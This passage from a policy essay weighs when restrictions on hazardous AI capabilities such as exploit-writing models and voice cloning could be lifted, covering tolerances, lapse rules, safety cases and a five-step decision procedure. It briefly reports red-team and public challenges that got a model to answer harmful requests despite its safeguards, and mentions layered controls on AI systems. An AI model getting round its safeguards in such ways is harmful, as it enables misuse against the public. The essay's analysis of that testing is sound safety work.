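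Their main historical example is encryption. The US government put export controls on encryption software, proposed that it always have a way to read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. People who asked in the 1990s whether encryption was too dangerous to release probably did not consider that restricting it could hold back online shopping.

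*AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by the same two writers and also from the Knight First Amendment Institute, adds the premise that a liberal state cannot legitimately limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. It counts estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe among these beliefs, because forecasters have no set of similar past events to work from and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The essay recommends policies that would be useful no matter what AI turns out to do, such as paying people to report software flaws.

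This argument is weaker against a company that chooses not to sell something than against a government that forbids the sale. Most limits on cyber and voice models are company policies, although a customer with no other supplier may not notice the difference. The lack of probabilities also weakens the case for ending a restriction, since someone who can't estimate the danger can't show that ending the restriction is safe. Analysts have more to work from in estimating voice-cloning fraud, which resembles hundreds of thousands of recorded frauds, than in estimating a biological attack, for which they have almost no past events.

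Kapoor and Narayanan also say that restricting access gives defenders a few months at most. For Mythos Preview it may be closer to a year, if the trend in open models continues. They accept that a restriction might help in the short run, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk. Their position is therefore compatible with a temporary restriction, as long as the government imposing it can say how defenders will use the time.

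### Letting restrictions lapse unless someone renews them

Under a third rule, each restriction expires on a set date unless its supporters justify it again with new evidence. This rule suits a capability that gets cheaper every year, because a justification from 2026 may no longer hold in 2028.

Finke considers fixed time limits for a hypothetical international agreement capping the computing power used to train AI models. Everyone can tell when a date has passed, and arms-control treaties provide precedents. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union ran for 15 years, with optional five-year extensions. But developers who expect the cap to end can spend the last months preparing to race, and everyone with a stake in the decision knows exactly when to lobby. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing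 it. If the parties can't agree on those conditions by then, they can extend the agreement by two years or end it.

A lapse rule can also end a restriction by accident. If the fraud figures arrive three months late, the limit ends while losses are rising, though nobody decided to end it. This is tolerable for a hosted model, because its developer can restore the limits. A regulator could therefore let limits on hosted access lapse by default but require explicit approval before anyone publishes the weights.

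### Whether anyone can prove a negative

A tolerance lets developers meet the burden of proof without proving a negative, which people who oppose that burden often say is impossible. Nobody can prove that no criminal will ever use a model to rob a bank, but evidence can support a claim that the risk is below a limit, as the random test of 60 companies does. Bank records can show that losses to one kind of scam stayed below £75 million.

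The reply is much better for rare catastrophes, where confirming a tolerance of one attack in 1,000 years from incident records alone would take about 3,000 years without an attack. A rule that demands such proof amounts to a permanent restriction and should be presented as one. Asking for positive evidence, as *Affirmative safety* recommends, is more manageable because testers can measure within months how well DNA-order screening works or how long it takes to detect an outbreak. Getting from these measurements to the risk of a catastrophe still requires a chain of estimates. No feasible evidence will show with 95 percent confidence that attacks are as rare as one in 1,000 years, so the decision-maker has to accept either a lower standard or an indefinite restriction.

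The party imposing a restriction has the same difficulty, because to show that the restriction prevented attacks, it has to establish what would have happened without it. The impossibility of proving a negative therefore doesn't help decide which side should carry the burden of proof.

### Who should set the tolerance

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These are the average scores for the statements about who should set thresholds.

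| Who should set thresholds | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies for now, governments later | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

Across the whole survey, the experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56), and next most strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They were neutral (0.00) on whether a developer should be forbidden to release a model that exceeds a risk threshold, mainly because they didn't trust current methods of estimating risk. The survey predates the cyber models of 2026, and it asked who should set thresholds, not who should have to prove that a model meets one. About two-thirds of the participants came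 from four countries, including Canada, so the results are weak evidence of opinion elsewhere.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, give a historical reason not to let companies set the acceptable level of risk. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr held that in a democracy, technical experts estimate a risk and society decides how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies now make that decision because governments have not, and that the companies justify loose limits by pointing to a race with China. On this view, armies and power companies then adopt models that are unreliable and open to new kinds of attack, so the loose limits damage national security even though people defend them on national security grounds.

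Khlaaf and Myers West mean limits on the risk from systems that an army or power company uses itself. They don't show that selling a flaw-finding model to the public would harm security, and they give no measurements of damage from looser limits. But their argument applies to a government that raises a capability threshold to keep its companies ahead of a rival, since that government should count the extra attacks on its own hospitals and power stations. They also object to Google DeepMind's suggestion that a safety case can help set a safety target. A safety case can show that a system meets a limit, but somebody else must choose the limit first.

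### Finke's criteria for relaxing a limit

The next choice after setting a tolerance is which conditions would have to hold before a limit is relaxed. Finke judges conditions by four criteria. A condition is accurate if it holds only when the risk has really fallen, even when interested parties try to manipulate it. It is verifiable if everyone can agree on whether it has been met. The other two criteria are how much freedom it leaves each country and whether earlier treaties have used it successfully. He puts accuracy first and verifiability third. The ratings below are his own judgements.

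| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date passes | Low | High |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium |

An absence of incidents is easy to check because people can count incidents, and courts and insurers already put a value on damage. It is only a moderately accurate measure because the record comes from models that the agreement allows, so it is weak evidence about the stronger models that would follow. Staged incidents can also distort the count.

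Preparedness, by which Finke means both safety research and society's resilience, is close to what the signatories care about, but they would struggle to agree on how much is enough. A panel of experts could decide, though governments may weigh the risks differently. Finke describes a more concrete test from Zou and colleagues (2025), in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a model give harmful answers to ten requests. No tester succeeded on all ten. When the researchers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. The first test was easy to verify but gave the wrong impression of how well the model would hold up.

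Finke rates the verifiability of incidents as "high", which is probably too generous for fraud and break-ins, where the number of incidents found depends on who is looking and for what. He does acknowledge that it may be unclear whether to attribute a harm to an AI system or its user.

Serious incidents are good evidence for keeping a limit, but their absence is weak evidence for removing it. A regulator can therefore require progress in preparedness before loosening a limit and treat incidents only as a reason to stop loosening it.

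### Combining the indicators

#### An index

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes three groups of indicators for measuring how well a country could cope with AI risks. Vulnerability covers background conditions, such as how heavily a country relies on digital services. Coping capacity covers the immediate response, and includes patch adoption rates and stocks of medicines. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

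A trial of the framework on Australia used public data and did not attempt an overall score. It found gaps worth closing, for example in stockpiles for health emergencies. It could not establish whether Australia was resilient enough, because nobody has defined "enough". Many of the sources were rankings, and a country can rank first even if every country is badly prepared. The team also found no cybersecurity index that published useful detail below its headline scores.

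Combining the indicators into one score would also hide weak sectors. Suppose banks stop 95 percent of a certain kind of attack, telecoms companies 90 percent, hospitals 85 percent and water companies 10 percent. The average is 70 percent, but if attackers can choose their target, they will go after water companies, where nine in ten attacks succeed. Multiplying the four scores and taking the fourth root, a common way to penalise low scores, still gives 52 percent.

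The right calculation depends on how the defences are arranged. If an attacker has to get past several defences, the chances of passing each one multiply, so a strong defence can make up for a weak one. If the attacker can choose among several routes, the most weakly defended route matters most, and strengthening the others doesn't help. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same distinction about controls on AI systems. Restricting access can reduce the load on monitoring, but when a critical barrier fails, improvements elsewhere may not make up for it. The paper suggests that some fields will need several separate criteria.

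#### A probabilistic model of the attack

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends using Bayesian networks instead of company thresholds that treat a model as either dangerous or not and rely on undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant". A Bayesian network is a diagram whose nodes are uncertain quantities, such as whether an employee follows a rule, and whose links show how one quantity changes the probability of another. Analysts fill in the probabilities from tests, records or expert opinion, and revise them when new evidence arrives.

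A simple multiplication leaves out the links. In the earlier call-back example, the rule stops 51 percent of attempts because staff follow it 60 percent of the time. Suppose that 60 percent is an average, and staff follow the rule on 80 percent of ordinary requests but only 30 percent of urgent ones, which make up 40 percent of all requests. Once criminals learn to make every request urgent, the rule stops only 26 percent of attempts. A network with a node for urgency would show this, and the regulator would know to test urgent requests first.

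However, a network covers only the routes that somebody thought of, and many of its probabilities will be guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to probabilities without a basis applies fully to a model of a catastrophe, but much less to a model of fraud, where testers can measure most of the nodes.

#### A safety case

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for an invented AI assistant whose safeguards have to keep novices from causing large-scale harm. The top claim is that the assistant doesn't raise risk above a threshold T. Lower claims support it, each backed by evidence or further claims.

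The developer first pays a red team, people who try to defeat the safeguards, and records how many harmful requests each member gets answered over time. The developer doesn't ban accounts during this test, but whenever the safeguards would have banned a member, it adds a separately estimated time for getting a new account to that member's total. A second model converts the hours into risk. It estimates how many novices would attempt the harm and succeed without the assistant, and how many would with it, given the delay the safeguards cause. The difference is the added risk, which the developer compares with T.

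The case also has to stay true after release. The red team keeps working, and the developer promises to correct any problem within a month of seeing risk rise towards T. Estimated risk therefore has to stay below T for the month ahead, even if the safeguards suddenly stop working. This is a much clearer commitment than a promise to monitor, but it can't apply to published weights, which the developer has no way to correct.

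Clymer and colleagues leave out arguments that society has become more resilient. A case for adequate defence would need a different top claim, that expected harm stays below the tolerance after the restriction ends. It would also need a branch for each route of attack and each group of targets. A regulator could use a probabilistic model to support the branches that have data, and an index to check for missing groups. Writing out the argument makes its weak points easier to find. If a case rests on ten independent claims, each 95 percent likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60 percent.

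The developer also chooses which claims to include. Safety engineers deal with this by adding defeaters to the case. These are reasons a claim might be false, and the developer has to answer them. An outside reviewer should write some of the defeaters.

### When an indicator becomes a target

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues agreed that this applies to AI thresholds, with an average score of 1.20.

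Anthropic's patch figures show how easily this could happen. By November 2026 maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported, or 12.4 percent. Suppose a regulator promised to raise the threshold once the rate reached 90 percent. A company in Anthropic's position could reach the target without any extra patches by reporting only 699 flaws, chosen because their maintainers were likely to respond. Users would be worse off, because maintainers can't repair flaws that nobody reports to them. Banks could similarly meet a target for call-back rules by writing a rule that covers only payments above a million pounds.

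A regulator can make rates harder to game by setting the denominator in advance. For a patch rate, the denominator could be all the flaws that a specified model finds in a random sample of widely used programs. The tolerance and the list of indicators should be public so that companies know what they have to achieve, but the particular programs, offices and test calls should stay secret until the test is over. Pairing indicators also helps, because a company that withholds hard flaws to improve its patch rate will do worse when testers run the same model on the patched software.

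### A decision procedure

These pieces combine into five steps. If a required figure is missing, the party that wants to loosen the restriction loses the case, unless whoever holds the figure refused to provide it.

1. **Set the tolerance first.** A public body, advised by a panel, states the largest yearly harm it will accept, for a named form of release, period and territory. It sets a separate limit for catastrophic harm, and records whether the claim is that defences are better, that the capability is available elsewhere, or that someone overestimated the danger.
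2. **Set a minimum for every group.** The body lists the indicators it needs and a pass mark for each group of targets. A high score for one group can't make up for a failure in another.
3. **Have somebody independent measure.** The measurer has no stake in the result, fixes the definitions beforehand and rejects data that are too old for the decision.
4. **Loosen in stages.** Each stage has to be large enough to show the harm that would stop the next one. The weights come last, if at all.
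5. **Fix the triggers for reversal.** The body publishes the numbers that would restore the limits, and a date on which the decision lapses unless somebody renews it.

The table applies the steps to two proposals for hosted models. In the first, every customer could use a model as capable as Mythos Preview to find flaws and write exploits. In the second, a company would stop vetting the British customers of its voice-cloning service.

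| Step | Flaw discovery | Voice cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | Fails | Fails if attempts double |
| Minimum for every group | Fails | Fails |
| Independent measurement | Passes in part | Passes in part |
| Stages | Passes in part | Fails on fraud counts alone |
| Reversal | Passes | Passes for this one service |

#### Flaw discovery

Company frameworks seldom state a tolerance, so one has to be assumed. Even their capability thresholds are mostly described in words rather than numbers. Stelling and colleagues found that only one of Anthropic's thresholds, on automating AI research, had a reasonably precise number, and that Anthropic did not explain how it would measure it.

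Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion a year in added harm worldwide as a reference tolerance. They estimate that $18 billion would remain even with perfect defences against phishing and common malware, so other defences would have to stop 94 percent of that to meet the tolerance. In ExploitGym, standard protections stopped 71 percent of Mythos Preview's working attacks. If they stopped the same share of the remaining harm, $5.2 billion would be left. That assumption is generous because many targets already have these protections. The inputs are mostly guesses, but the $5.2 billion estimate would have to be more than five times too high for the proposal to pass.

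The assumed pass mark for the second step is that 90 percent of reported flaws have been patched and the patches installed. Maintainers have patched 12.4 percent. If users install those patches at the median pace in Verizon's data, about 6 percent of reported flaws will be closed on a typical system 55 days after the patches come out. Volunteer-maintained software fails most clearly, and averaging the volunteers' figures with those of Mozilla's paid staff would hide the backlog.

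Only some of the evidence is measured independently. AISI runs its own attack tests, but Anthropic counts the patches, and its two totals disagree. Nobody has used the model to attack a random sample of real companies, or measured how many of the affected systems have installed the patches.

Anthropic has done better on staging, as its steps from selected partners to Fable 5.1 show. To pass this step fully, it would have to publish, before starting each stage, what result would stop it from moving to the next.

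The proposal passes the last step because Anthropic showed that it could withdraw a hosted model when it suspended Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026. A trigger could use VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws. Attackers normally exploit about 1 percent of flaws. At that rate, there is less than a 4 percent chance that they would exploit nine or more of the next 442 flaws that Anthropic's models find. A trigger set at nine would catch a doubling of the rate only about half the time, so it would need others alongside it, such as a count of flaws that attackers exploited before a patch existed.

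The procedure would need different evidence for a claim that the capability is already available. Someone could point to GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, and say it already builds working attacks on Firefox. But testers would have to run it and the model being assessed against the same hardened targets. The open model Kimi K3 trailed badly in a test of that kind.

#### Voice cloning

A cloned voice would probably help two scams most. In Britain in 2025, criminals posing as police or bank staff took £55.5 million, and criminals posing as senior managers took £5.6 million, a total of £61.1 million. If the tolerance for the two together were £75 million a year, losses could rise by 23 percent before reaching it. If unvetted access doubled attempts, with the same chance of success and loss per case, losses would reach £122 million and the proposal would fail the first step.

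Better defences could rescue part of the proposal. On the assumed figures for call-backs, getting staff to follow the rule 90 percent of the time instead of 60 would cut the share of manager frauds that get through from 49 to 23 percent. Losses from twice as many attempts would then be £5.3 million, slightly less than now. But a rule for payment staff doesn't protect bank customers who make the payment themselves because they believe the police are on the line. Losses in this group would still double to £111 million. The proposal therefore fails the second step because of these customers, although the payment offices would pass. Victims abroad are another group, and British figures don't count them.

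Measurement is more independent here than for software flaws, because UK Finance checks what each bank submits and ONS interviews the public without going through the banks. But neither source identifies cloned voices. The 60 percent figure for staff who follow the rule is also an assumption, though a regulator could replace it with a measurement by making test calls.

Staged release fails if the regulator relies on the fraud count. There were 197 manager frauds in 2025, or about 49 a quarter. With a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the regulator should react to 62 or more in a quarter. The true rate would have to rise by about 40 percent to give an 80 percent chance of reaching that count. A trial open to a tenth of the eventual fraudsters would therefore reveal the problem only if full release would raise the number of cases to about five times the current level. Test calls with the new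 model, made to a random sample of offices and of customers who agree to take part, would detect much smaller changes.

The company can restore its vetting if the count reaches 62, but there is a nearly one-in-three chance that random variation alone would set off this trigger at least once in two years. The first response should therefore be limited, such as pausing new accounts for a month while investigators look at the cases. The regulator should also count frauds by the date of payment and correct for late reports. Restoring the limits would not affect fraudsters who had already moved to a voice model running on their own computers.
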